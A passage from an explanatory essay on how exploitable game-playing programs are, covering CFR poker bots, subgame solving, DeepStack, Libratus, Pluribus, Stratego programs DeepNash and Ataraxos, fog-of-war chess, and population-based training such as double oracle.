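A less obvious problem is that a program may have solved only a simplified version of the game. In 2007 limit hold'em was too big for CFR, so Zinkevich and colleagues solved a version that sorted similar hands into ten groups per betting round and treated all the hands in a group alike. Within that version, their strategy's exploitability was only 2.2 thousandths of a big blind. They warned that it might lose much more to an opponent who could tell the hands apart, which nobody could check at the time.

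By 2011 researchers had a method fast enough to compute best responses in the full game. An extended version of the Cepheus paper (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives the results for older bots from the same university. The bots listed below all used some form of CFR. The first two columns of numbers are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and the last column shows the result of the formula above for each bot.

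| Bot | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus | Hands for a perfect opponent to show an edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 | 760 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 | 350 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 | 3,700 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 | 6,000 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 | 49,000 |
| Cepheus | 1 | – | 69 million |

A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Hyperborean 2009 would lose more than half that much against the right opponent, but it lost only 19 to Cepheus, less than its predecessors had, and the top bots of the period beat one another by tiny margins. The 2009 version did better in matches because its designers had solved the game in pieces, which allowed finer distinctions between hands but gave up any guarantee that the pieces would fit together.

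So we can't judge how safe a strategy is from the method that produced it or from its match results. KataGo's ordinary games didn't reveal its weakness either, but in limit hold'em researchers can measure the worst case. These figures are upper limits, because a best response covers trillions of situations and researchers computed it with full access to the bot. A person who studied Hyperborean 2009 would have won only part of the 441.

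### Three or more players

In the earlier three-player game of heads and tails, two players who coordinate can beat a third who plays an equilibrium. An equilibrium player can lose even without coordination, because a game may have several equilibria. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar game, in which each player chooses 0 or 1, the odd one out loses 1, and the other two win ½ each. "Everybody chooses 0" and "everybody chooses 1" are both equilibria. A player who has learned to choose 0 will lose every round to two opponents who have each learned to choose 1.

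In the Lemonade Stand game, an example in Brown and Sandholm (2019), each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far from the others as possible. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. Facebook AI points out that players who each work out an equilibrium separately will probably not end up evenly spaced.

The two-player proof doesn't extend to three players because it relies on there being a single opponent. With two opponents, one can make a move that costs me money and gives it to the other. The equilibrium condition rules out only moves that benefit the person making them. It also doesn't cover two people changing their play at once.

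In a symmetric game, the natural target is an equal share of the total payoff. Ge and colleagues prove that in some of these games no strategy, equilibrium or not, can guarantee that share against opponents who play differently from one another, even if each opponent's strategy is fixed and they don't collude. A guarantee can also be impossible when the opponents all play alike but adapt freely. A player can be sure of an equal share only if the opponents share one strategy and change it slowly, and the player learns what that strategy is.

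These are worst cases, and programs can still do well in games with more than two players. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) describes a program that used an exact equilibrium strategy in a three-player game with hidden information and beat a range of realistic opponents. A poker bot has also beaten professionals at six-player tables. But these programs, like any others, have to be judged by who tried to beat them and how hard they tried.

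### Winning more without giving up safety

The uniform mixture in rock-paper-scissors breaks even on average, even against someone who always plays rock. Every reply to it does equally well, so the opponent can't make a mistake. In poker, an equilibrium player can profit because opponents do make mistakes, such as calling with a hand they should always fold. Cepheus beats its opponents this way, but it won only 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand from Hyperborean 2009, out of a possible 441.

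A program has to leave the equilibrium to win more, and that exposes it to losses. Always playing paper gains 0.1 a game from the 40/30/30 player but loses 1 a game if that player switches to scissors. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) shows that a program can limit this risk over a whole series. Its algorithm mostly plays the equilibrium and gives a tiny weight to a second strategy that learns from results. The algorithm doubles that weight whenever the equilibrium appears to have missed enough winnings. In symmetric zero-sum games, its total expected loss stays below a constant however long the series lasts, while its winnings against a fixed, exploitable opponent grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The full result requires an equilibrium that uses every action. Otherwise the program can exploit only mistakes that it can punish with actions the equilibrium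 uses.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a program that limits the risk of each hand instead. The program counts how often the opponent takes each action and builds a cautious model from the differences it can confirm statistically. It then solves a modified game in which the opponent follows the model part of the time and plays freely otherwise. The more often the opponent must follow the model, the more aggressive the resulting strategy. Before using a strategy, the program computes that strategy's exploitability in the real game and rejects it if the result exceeds a set limit. A wrong model can therefore make the program miss a profit, but can't make it more exploitable than the limit allows.

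In Leduc hold'em with a limit of 0.15 chips per hand, the program gained an average of 0.209 chips per hand over the equilibrium guarantee against 24 flawed opponents. A simpler method, which played a best response to the same model half the time, gained slightly more, 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04. Li and Huang also tried an opponent who played badly as bait and then switched to a best response. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand to this opponent, while the same system without a limit lost 1.25.

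This kind of safety takes time and reduces winnings. A perfect exploiter would have gained 1.17 chips per hand from the same 24 opponents. It takes roughly 1,000 observations to establish that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time rather than 10%, and 800 hands supply only tens of observations for each kind of situation. Of 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread out, the program acted against one within 800 hands and seven within 5,000. Checking a strategy takes milliseconds in Leduc, which has just 288 information sets, but becomes a serious obstacle in larger games.

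Hidden cards make the learning harder still. When a player folds, nobody sees their hand, so if two opponents fold equally often but with different cards, more hands of ordinary play won't tell them apart. In *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026), the program sometimes chooses lines of play that lead to a showdown, where players reveal their cards, while keeping its worst-case loss within a set limit. It can then work out which hands an opponent folds by subtracting the ones they continue with. With a million hands against one opponent who folded too often, this raised the gain the program could certify by about 43%. The limit on losses holds even if the opponent adapts, but the estimates assume that the opponent doesn't.

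A neural network can learn to exploit people without any of these calculations. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trained one to read the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. It won about 1 big blind per hand from weak players in Leduc, twice as much as a similar program trained only against its own past versions. It also performed competitively against equilibrium players, but that is a mild test because they don't exploit most weaknesses. The hand-made weak opponents it trained against never adapted, so its winnings from them don't show how it would do against someone who plays badly on purpose and then switches strategy.

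## Poker bots against professionals who tried to adapt

In limit hold'em, Cepheus plays so close to equilibrium that looking for weaknesses to exploit is pointless. No-limit hold'em lets players bet any number of chips they have left, which raises the number of decision points from about 10^13 to 10^161. Nobody can compute an equilibrium for a game of that size, or measure exactly how far a bot is from one, so the evidence on how exploitable these bots are comes from matches against professionals and from programs that search for weaknesses. Professionals won the first major no-limit match, in 2015, and lost the next three.

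Researchers report results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb. Professionals consider 50 mbb a sizable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb.

### A strategy for a simpler game

Like the early limit bots, most no-limit bots start from a simplified game, or abstraction, that groups similar hands together. The no-limit version also allows only a few bet sizes. Counterfactual regret minimization finds a near-equilibrium of this smaller game, which the bot uses as its blueprint for the real game. When an opponent bets an amount the smaller game leaves out, the bot has to treat it as one of the amounts in the blueprint.

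Claudico, a bot from Carnegie Mellon University, picked at random between the two nearest sizes. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, gives the formula. Let x be the opponent's bet as a fraction of the pot, and let A and B be the nearest smaller and larger sizes in the abstraction. Claudico treated the bet as A with probability

(B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

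and as B otherwise. If somebody bets 100 chips into a pot of 500, and the nearest sizes are no bet at all and a quarter of the pot, the formula gives 1/6. One time in six, Claudico would respond as if the player had checked, and otherwise as if they had bet 125 chips. Either way, it would now have the wrong figure for the size of the pot.

An earlier version of Claudico had beaten every other entrant in a 2014 computer poker competition. In April and May 2015, Claudico played 20,000 hands against each of four leading specialists in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and lost by an average of 92 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The loss was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%.

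Claudico made some of its worst errors because it misread bet sizes. In one hand, it had put nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips into the pot but played as if it had put in about 7,000, so it folded when a call would have been profitable. In another, an opponent raised by slightly less than the smallest raise in the abstraction. The formula had about a 3% chance of treating this raise as a call, and that time it did. Claudico later folded a strong hand after putting in three quarters of its chips. Doug Polk, one of the four players, seemed to consider such misreadings its biggest weakness, and Ganzfried warns that they add up when opponents deliberately provoke them.

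### A test that strong competition bots failed

People who play against a bot see only a small part of its strategy. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a test program, local best response, that can look up how likely the bot is to fold, call or raise with each possible hand in any situation. The program applies Bayes' rule to the bot's actions so far to calculate how likely the bot is to hold each hand. It then estimates what each of its own options would earn if neither player bet again, and chooses the option with the highest estimate.

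For example, suppose there are 100 chips in the pot and the program would win 40% of the time if both players checked to the end. Checking is worth 40 chips. If the program bets 100 instead, the bot folds half of the time, and the program wins 30% of the remaining hands. Betting is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100) = 45

so the program bets. This is far from perfect play because it looks only one action ahead. But the program plays legal poker, so a perfect opponent would win at least as much from the same bot.

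| Bot | Most that local best response won (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |
| Experimental bot that doesn't group cards | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | −383 (the test program lost) |

Slumbot and Act1 finished second and third in the 2016 computer poker competition, where all matches among the top three were decided by less than 24 mbb. Local best response won more than four times as much from each of them as it could have won from a player who folds every hand. Like the older limit bots, they tried to approximate an equilibrium and probably came close in their simplified games, but they were still very exploitable in the real game.

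Grouping cards caused most of the losses. The test program won 3,852 mbb from Hyperborean 2014 using only all-in and pot-sized bets, both of which Hyperborean's abstraction included. The experimental bot treated every hand separately but could include only those two bet sizes. A perfect opponent limited to those sizes would have won just 90 mbb from it, but the test program won 2,403 mbb by using other sizes.

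The specialists had won only 92 mbb from Claudico. Claudico wasn't among the tested bots, and it may have had smaller weaknesses because it recalculated its strategy for the last betting round. But it relied on the same kind of abstraction, so the players probably found only a small part of the weaknesses a program could have found. They couldn't look up what Claudico would do with other hands, or see the hands it folded.

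Even a program can fail to find these weaknesses. Lisý and Bowling's program won only 574 mbb from Hyperborean 2014 when it could choose among 56 bet sizes from the first round, but it won 4,675 when it had to check or call until the third round, because it no longer bet large amounts too early. Researchers who had tried only the first version might have thought Hyperborean less exploitable than a player who folds every hand.

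### Recalculating the strategy during play

A bot can avoid much of this error by solving a part of the game in more detail once play reaches it, which is poker's equivalent of search. Unlike a chess program, a poker bot must also consider situations that it could have reached but didn't, because what the opponent could have earned there affects which hands the opponent brings into the current situation.

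In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain this with an invented game. Ann flips a coin and looks at it without showing Bob. She can then sell the coin or play. Selling earns her $0.50 if the coin landed heads and costs her $0.50 if it landed tails. If she plays, Bob guesses which side came up, and Ann loses $1 if he is right and wins $1 if he is wrong.

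If Bob always guesses heads, Ann sells when she has heads and plays when she has tails, and averages $0.75. If he always guesses tails, she does the reverse and averages $0.25. Bob does best by guessing heads 25% of the time. Ann then averages $0.50 with heads and −$0.50 with tails, whether she sells or plays, so she breaks even overall. If the two selling prices were swapped, Bob should guess heads 75% of the time. He guesses only after Ann decides not to sell, yet his best strategy depends on what she could have earned by selling.

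If Bob's blueprint assumes Ann plays three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails, he calculates a 60% chance of heads once she plays and always guesses heads. Ann can exploit this by playing only with tails, which earns her $0.75 on average. This method is called unsafe subgame solving because it relies on the opponent having followed the blueprint. Claudico used it for the last betting round, but Polk still thought that round was the strongest part of its play.

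Safe subgame solving calculates a new strategy as if the opponent could choose, for each hand they might hold, between facing that strategy and taking what the hand would have earned against the old one. This pushes the bot toward a strategy that doesn't make any hand more valuable than before. If Bob's old strategy was to guess each side half the time, playing was worth nothing to Ann. Always guessing heads would make playing worth $1 to her when she has tails, so a safe method rules that out.

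Researchers can compute exploitability exactly in smaller versions of poker. In one version, unsafe solving cut exploitability by 94%, while safe solving cut it by 75%. In another, unsafe solving raised it from 41 to 397 mbb, while safe solving reduced it to about 10 mbb. Unsafe solving is therefore often effective but unreliable.

Recalculating also lets the bot respond to the exact amount of a bet. Brown and Sandholm set up a small game in which one player could bet an amount missing from the other's abstraction. Converting the bet to a nearby size, as Claudico did, left the second player exploitable for 1,465 mbb. Re-solving the rest of the hand after each such bet reduced this to 119 mbb.

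### DeepStack and Libratus

The next three bots recalculated their strategies during play, and all three won. Their opponents had very different amounts of time to study them.

| Bot | Opponents | Total hands | Hands per person | Bot's result (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 4 specialists | 80,000 | 20,000 | −92, ± about 100 |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 3,000 at most | +486 ± 40 |
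| Libratus, 2017 | 4 specialists | 120,000 | 30,000 | +147, ± about 80 |
| Pluribus, 2019 (six players) | 13 professionals | 10,000 | about 3,800 on average | +48, ± about 50 |

The ranges are 95% margins of error, estimated from the reported significance levels for Claudico and Libratus.

DeepStack, which researchers in Canada and the Czech Republic developed, solves its current situation again before every action. It looks ahead only to the end of the betting round in the early rounds. Beyond that, a neural network estimates what each hand is worth, given how likely both players are to hold every possible hand. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, prove that the method's exploitability is less than

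k₁ε + k₂/√T

where ε is the largest error in the network's estimates, T is the number of solving steps, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. But to play at human speed, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, and the proof doesn't cover that shortcut.

Local best response, a test program, lost to DeepStack under every setting the researchers tried. Older bots did much worse against it, but this result doesn't show that DeepStack is close to equilibrium. Local best response also lost 536 mbb to the experimental bot when it was limited to bet sizes that bot had trained on, although a perfect opponent would have won 90 mbb. Moravčík and colleagues conclude that finding DeepStack's flaws would take a more sophisticated search.

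The professionals who played DeepStack had four weeks to complete 3,000 hands, and 11 of the 33 finished. DeepStack beat ten of those 11 by statistically significant margins. But Brown and Sandholm, who built the rival bot Libratus, say in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that DeepStack's opponents weren't specialists in the two-player game. If they are right, its large margin may partly reflect weaker opposition.

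Luck also made it hard for the players to learn from their results. Martin Sturc, who did best of those who finished, won 515 mbb in chips, but lost 70 mbb after a correction that removes much of the luck. Over 3,000 hands, the margin of error on actual winnings was about 600 mbb or more, so a player who found a change in strategy worth 200 mbb couldn't have told from the chips whether it was working. In Go, by contrast, someone who tries the ring attack knows by the end of the game whether it worked.

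Even with analysis of the hands, it can be hard to tell whether a bot's play is a weakness. Claudico's developers removed its very large bets partway through the match because it often bluffed with the wrong hands. Dong Kim, one of the players, later told Ganzfried that, according to the players' analysis, those bets had been making money for the bot.

Professionals made a much more determined effort to study Libratus, which Sandholm's group built from scratch after scrapping Claudico, according to Communications of the ACM. In January 2017 it played four specialists for 20 days, with $120,000 of the prize money depending on their individual results. The four shared notes every day and, according to TribLive's *how a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world*, spent hours each night searching the hands for weaknesses. At one point they were convinced they had found a flaw (Overly,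 2017, *Artificial intelligence takes on the poker pros, and wins*), but all four lost.

Libratus's match against professionals is the best evidence that a no-limit bot can beat people who are trying to adapt to it, but Libratus was changing too. It added responses to the players' favorite bet sizes overnight, and it varied its own bet sizes by up to 8% from hand to hand. The match therefore doesn't show how long a version that stayed fixed would have kept winning.

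Libratus also lacked a complete equilibrium guarantee. In the first two betting rounds, it usually followed a detailed blueprint and rounded unfamiliar bets. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains that recalculating so early required too much computation, because Libratus always had to solve through to the end of the hand. From the third round on, it recalculated, using the unsafe method once, when it first reached that round, and the safe method afterward.

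Libratus was much stronger with recalculation. Against Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 computer competition, its blueprint alone lost 8 mbb (±15), but with recalculation it won 63 mbb (±28). Search and equilibrium are hard to separate as explanations for dominance in poker, because bots use search to get closer to equilibrium.

### Six players and no guarantee

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm built for six-player no-limit hold'em, couldn't rely on the two-player theorem. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* describes their goal as consistently beating elite professionals rather than satisfying any particular definition of equilibrium. Pluribus computed its blueprint strategy through self-play in eight days on a single server, which cost about $144 at 2019 cloud prices. After the first betting round, it searched for a better strategy during play, but it didn't adapt to its opponents.

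In the main match, Pluribus played against five professionals at a time over 12 days. It won about $480 per 100 hands, or 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, according to Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*. Carnegie Mellon University also reports that Pluribus beat Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, who each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of it.

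Several things probably helped Pluribus win without a guarantee. Even with six players, counterfactual regret minimization learns to avoid actions that are worse than some alternative no matter what the opponents do. Pluribus also balances its play across all the hands it could be holding, so its bets reveal little about its cards. Professionals playing for themselves have little reason to coordinate against it. Many hands are also soon down to two players, after which one can win only what the other loses.

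But the professionals had little chance to adapt in these matches. On average, each of the 13 professionals played about an eighth as many hands as each of Libratus's opponents, and the lineup kept changing. Even over the full 10,000 hands, the margin of error was as large as Pluribus's winnings, so no single player could have measured whether a new approach worked. Elias and Ferguson faced the same strategy in every seat, which should have made it easier to study, but they played separately and had only 5,000 hands each. The results are evidence that Pluribus beats strong professionals on average, but they don't show much about what a group could achieve after months of practice against the same frozen bot.

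### The record up to 2026

These matches are still the main evidence. In 2026, Murgoci and colleagues listed DeepStack, Libratus, Pluribus and AlphaHoldem among the state-of-the-art poker bots. AlphaHoldem, from 2022, learned through self-play and matches older equilibrium methods with far less computation. All four bots treat each hand as if it were the first against that opponent, so they can't exploit a player's habits. Murgoci and colleagues built a program that can, but they tested it only in two tiny research games. They also report that language models struggle to match dedicated poker bots, especially against near-equilibrium play.

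Professionals have not been able to keep looking for weaknesses in Libratus. Brown and Sandholm withheld its code because people play no-limit poker for money, and published only pseudocode for its main parts. But KataGo's developers let anyone download the program, so researchers could train an attacker against it.

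## Stratego and fog-of-war chess with and without search

DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus all searched during play, so their matches don't show how they would have done against the same professionals without search. Stratego allows a closer comparison because DeepMind's DeepNash plays it with almost no search, while Ataraxos, a later and much stronger program, can play with or without search.

### Why poker-style search becomes too large

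In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their own four rows of a 10×10 board. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and usually the lower-ranked one comes off the board. Capturing the enemy Flag wins the game. Some pieces are identical, so the number of possible set-ups for one player is

40! / (8! · 6! · 5! · 4! · 4! · 4! · 3! · 2!) ≈ 1.4 × 10^33

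and the two players together have about 10^66. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, put the size of the game tree at about 10^535, which is 10^175 times larger than that of Go.

A poker bot that recalculates its strategy during a hand has to consider every hand the opponent might hold. Two-player hold'em has 1,326 possible hands. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Ataraxos, points out that these methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. At the start of a Stratego game, the opponent's pieces could be arranged in more than 10^33 ways.

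A program could instead guess one arrangement of the enemy pieces at a time and search as if both players could see the whole board. But that search would assign no value to bluffing, or to sending a weak piece to identify a strong one.

### DeepNash and regularized Nash dynamics

DeepNash tries to learn an equilibrium strategy during training, so that it has little need to calculate during the game. Counterfactual regret minimization relies on averaging, but averaging a large neural network's strategy over billions of games is impractical. DeepNash instead uses a method called regularized Nash dynamics, which makes the current strategy itself settle down. It repeats three steps:

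1. Choose a reference strategy ρ for each player and change the payoffs. If a player takes action a with probability π(a), subtract η · ln(π(a)/ρ(a)) from that player's payoff and add it to the opponent's. The constant η sets how strongly this discourages moving away from the reference.
2. Let both players learn in the modified game until their strategies stop changing.
3. Make the resulting strategies the new references and start again.

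In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a point from the second if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. At equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. In this example, η = 1, the first player starts by choosing heads 80% of the time, and the second starts at 50%. In the modified game, the players' strategies stop changing when each chooses every action with probability proportional to ρ · e^Q, where Q is the action's average payoff in the original game.

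| After round | First player chooses heads | Second player chooses heads |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 51% | 33% |
| 3 | 41% | 41% |
| 4 | 41% | 50% |
| 5 | 45% | 54% |

The strategies oscillate around 50%, with swings that get smaller. In a two-player zero-sum game, repeating the steps exactly leads to a Nash equilibrium. DeepNash can only approximate the steps with a neural network, so the theory doesn't establish how close it gets. Perolat and colleagues considered it intractable to compute a best response in the full game, so they didn't measure DeepNash's exploitability. DeepNash also does some search, using a filter that looks two steps ahead and changed its play on fewer than 1.5% of turns.

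In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the Gravon website and reached third place in its ranking. The ranking is evidence of average strength, although DeepMind (2022) presented it as a sign of how hard the program was to exploit. According to Sokota and colleagues, the opponents didn't know they were playing a bot or that its strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. They were also much weaker than the best players, most of whom had left the site. Only 25 people appear in Gravon's final ranking for 2022.

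DeepNash played stronger opponents in demonstration games at the 2023 world championship. It won 19 and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who played it beat it. These results show that it wasn't dominating the best humans, though a few games per player are too few to measure how far it was from equilibrium.

### How Ataraxos searches

Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash. Training cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million. Ataraxos uses one network to choose the set-up and another to choose the moves, both trained by a policy gradient method, which shifts probability toward choices that lead to wins. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* reports that researchers had long assumed game-theoretic algorithms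 would do better than such methods in these games.

As with DeepNash, training penalizes the move network for departing from a reference strategy, but here the reference never changes. It picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's legal moves at random. Training begins with a strong penalty and large adjustments to the network, and gradually reduces both. When the researchers reduced the penalty too quickly, the network improved fast at first, but then its play lost variety. It stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

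A third network, the belief network, learned from the self-play games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos uses it to generate a sample of likely arrangements. Ataraxos tries every legal move against these arrangements and plays out about 1,000 continuations, each 40 moves long, using its move network for both sides. It then averages the network's estimates of the final positions to get a value q for each move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

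Ataraxos doesn't simply play the move with the highest value, because that would make it predictable. It picks at random, giving each move a probability proportional to

(e^q · ρ^0.002 · π^0.02)^(1/0.022)

where π is the probability from the move network and ρ is the probability from the random reference. Suppose that there are two moves with equal ρ, and the network gives the first 70% and the second 30%. If the search values the second move 0.02 higher, its probability rises to about 53%. If the difference is 0.10, it rises to about 98%.

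This takes much less computation than poker-style search because the program doesn't have to list every possible set-up. But it treats the opponent as another copy of Ataraxos, both when it guesses the hidden pieces and when it plays out the game. Both assumptions could be wrong against a person who arranges and moves their pieces very differently. The researchers tried to prepare the belief network for such opponents by randomly disabling parts of it during training, a standard technique that helps networks handle unfamiliar inputs.

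In a game with hidden information, search can make a good policy much worse. In one experiment, removing π from the formula, so that the search no longer stayed close to the trained policy, lowered Ataraxos's rating from 2218 to 1733, far below the 2095 of the move network without search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then exploits quirks in its own network that other opponents don't share.

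### The match with Pim Niemeijer

Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands has won four Stratego world championships and has spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. He played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks. He won once, drew four games and lost 15, which gave Ataraxos a score of 85%. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

Niemeijer knew the program wouldn't adapt to him, and he had time to prepare between games. He received $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a fixed fee, which gave him a reason to look for weaknesses. If he had found a method by the halfway point that won even half the time, he would have had only about a 1% chance of winning at most one of the last ten games. The match is therefore good evidence that the program had no weakness an expert could find within ten games and then use reliably.

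It provides little evidence about weaknesses that take longer to find, such as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones. Ataraxos also uses a new set-up in every game, and its opponent never sees the pieces that stay out of battle, so a person learns less from each loss than a Go player would.

### Turning the search off

The difference between DeepNash's record and Ataraxos's doesn't measure the value of search, because almost everything else changed too, including the training method, the networks and the opponents. The two programs have never played each other. When Sokota and colleagues proposed a match, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

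A comparison of Ataraxos with and without search changes much less. In games between programs, search raised its rating from 2095 to 2218, a lead of 123 points that implies a score of 67% against the version without search. Search gave the chess networks that Ruoss and colleagues tested a much larger gain, but Stratego ratings are less reliable because the randomness of good play can make differences in skill look smaller.

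An 85% score corresponds to a lead of about 301 Elo points over Niemeijer. If the 123 points from search carried over to human opponents, the move network alone would have led him by 178 points and scored about 74%. This rough estimate suggests that better training accounts for most of the improvement over DeepNash.

The researchers tested this against humans in Barrage Stratego, a shorter variant with eight pieces per side, using a version of Ataraxos trained separately for it. Nobody tested it in a human match at full Stratego. The belief network wasn't ready when the Barrage matches began, so the first three opponents faced the move network without search.

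| Opponent (world rank) | Search | Ataraxos won | Lost | Drawn | Ataraxos's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg (4) | no | 29 | 17 | 4 | 62% |
| Sébastien Crot (3) | no | 36 | 12 | 2 | 74% |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | no | 26 | 21 | 3 | 55% |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | yes | 31 | 14 | 5 | 67% |

The network without search won 91 games, lost 50 and drew 9 against three two-time world champions. So at least in Barrage Stratego, a program can beat the best players without looking ahead. However, the network's narrow lead over Niemeijer could easily have been luck.

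Niemeijer's two series are the closest thing to a controlled experiment with a human opponent. Ataraxos scored 12 percentage points higher with search, but the standard error of that difference is about 9 points, so chance could explain it. But Niemeijer did worse in the second series even though his 50 earlier games against the same set-up network and a similar style of play should have helped him. The result is consistent with a moderate benefit from search, and it gives no sign that he found anything in the first 50 games that worked against both versions.

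### Fog-of-war chess

In fog-of-war chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and a player wins by capturing the opponent's king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) introduced the program Obscuro, which relies on search far more than Ataraxos does. Obscuro has no policy network to choose moves without search.

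Hidden information causes a different problem in fog-of-war chess than in Stratego. A player usually has to consider at most about a million positions, which fit in a computer's memory. But the search methods from poker also have to include positions that the player has ruled out but that the opponent might think the player still considers possible, and so on through further levels of "I think that you think". The full set can have 10^18 members in fog-of-war chess, compared with at most 1.6 million in hold'em.

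Obscuro lists every position consistent with its observations and samples at most a few hundred of them. It builds a game tree from the sample and from its calculations on the previous move. To keep the tree small, it leaves out positions it has ruled out if it can determine that the opponent knows it has ruled them out. It then computes an approximate equilibrium of the tree with a form of counterfactual regret minimization, extends the lines that matter most, and repeats both steps until time runs out. The chess engine Stockfish scores new positions as if both players could see the whole board.

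The positions that Obscuro omits can sometimes affect the right move, so the method has no general equilibrium guarantee. It still beat the previous best program, scoring 55% even with a crude evaluation formula that counted only material and visible squares. The full version, which uses Stockfish's evaluation, scored 82% against the crude one, so good play also depends on good evaluation. Doubling the thinking time helps less as the time per move grows. Obscuro scored 56% with an eighth of a second per move against a copy that had a sixteenth, but only 52% with 16 seconds against a copy that had 8.

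Obscuro won 97 of 100 completed games against people rated 1450 to 2006. It then won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked player on Chess.com, who was rated 2318. The match lasted two days, so this player had one night to analyze the first ten games. Each side had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move, a popular speed for this variant that leaves a person little time to work out a new plan during play. The match shows that Obscuro was stronger than the best human under these conditions, but it gives much less evidence than Niemeijer's three weeks with Ataraxos about play against opponents who have adapted.

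Obscuro may be easier to exploit because it limits how much it randomizes its moves. After computing an equilibrium, it picks from at most three moves, and it randomizes only when its calculations suggest that doing so is safe. This version scored 70% against one that randomized more freely. But neither version adapted to the other's play, so the test measured the benefit of playing the best moves more often without measuring how much an opponent could gain from Obscuro being more predictable.

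## Training against exploiters and populations

Ataraxos learned Stratego by playing only against itself, with a penalty that kept its play varied. For StarCraft II, DeepMind built a large population of opponents for its program AlphaStar. Some of them were exploiters, agents that train only to beat one agent or group of agents. If weaknesses come from gaps in what training covers, exploiters should help, because they search for mistakes that the program would otherwise have to find by chance.

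### Why self-play can go in circles

Suppose each new version of a rock-paper-scissors program learns the best response to the version before it. If the first version plays rock, the second learns paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. The fourth version is the same as the first, even though each version beat its predecessor and training seemed to be going well.

Learning in small steps doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) points out that policy gradient methods, like the one that trained Ataraxos, generally cycle or behave chaotically in games with hidden information unless something dampens them.

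One remedy is fictitious self-play, where the program trains against all its past versions equally often. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture of all versions converges to a Nash equilibrium, but slowly, because the hundredth version makes up only 1% of the mixture. Rudolph and colleagues calculated exact exploitability for a small board game with hidden moves and found that after 512 rounds, fictitious play was still about 190 times as exploitable as a modern form of counterfactual regret minimization.

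In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) measured how much AlphaStar forgot depending on which opponents it trained against. They simplified the game to one map, with both sides playing Protoss, one of the game's three races.

| Training opponents | Rating against test agents | Win rate against its most difficult past version |
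|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, mainly the difficult ones | 1273 | 70% |
| Half current version, half difficult past versions | 1540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced an agent rated almost as high as the best method's, but it typically lost more than half its games against at least one earlier version of itself, a weakness that could not be seen from the rating alone.

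### Double oracle

Double oracle, which Brendan McMahan and two colleagues introduced in 2003, keeps old strategies but doesn't weight them equally. Each player starts with a small population of strategies, and the method repeats four steps:

1. Make a table of the average result for every strategy in one population against every strategy in the other.
2. Compute a Nash equilibrium of this small game, which gives each player a mixture of the strategies in their population.
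3. For each player, search the full game for the best response to the other player's mixture.
4. Add the best responses to the populations and start again. Stop when neither player can gain from a best response.

Here is what happens in rock-paper-scissors if both players start with only rock.

| Round | Population | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | paper | 1 |
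| 2 | rock, paper | paper | scissors | 1 |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | a third of each | any move | 0 |

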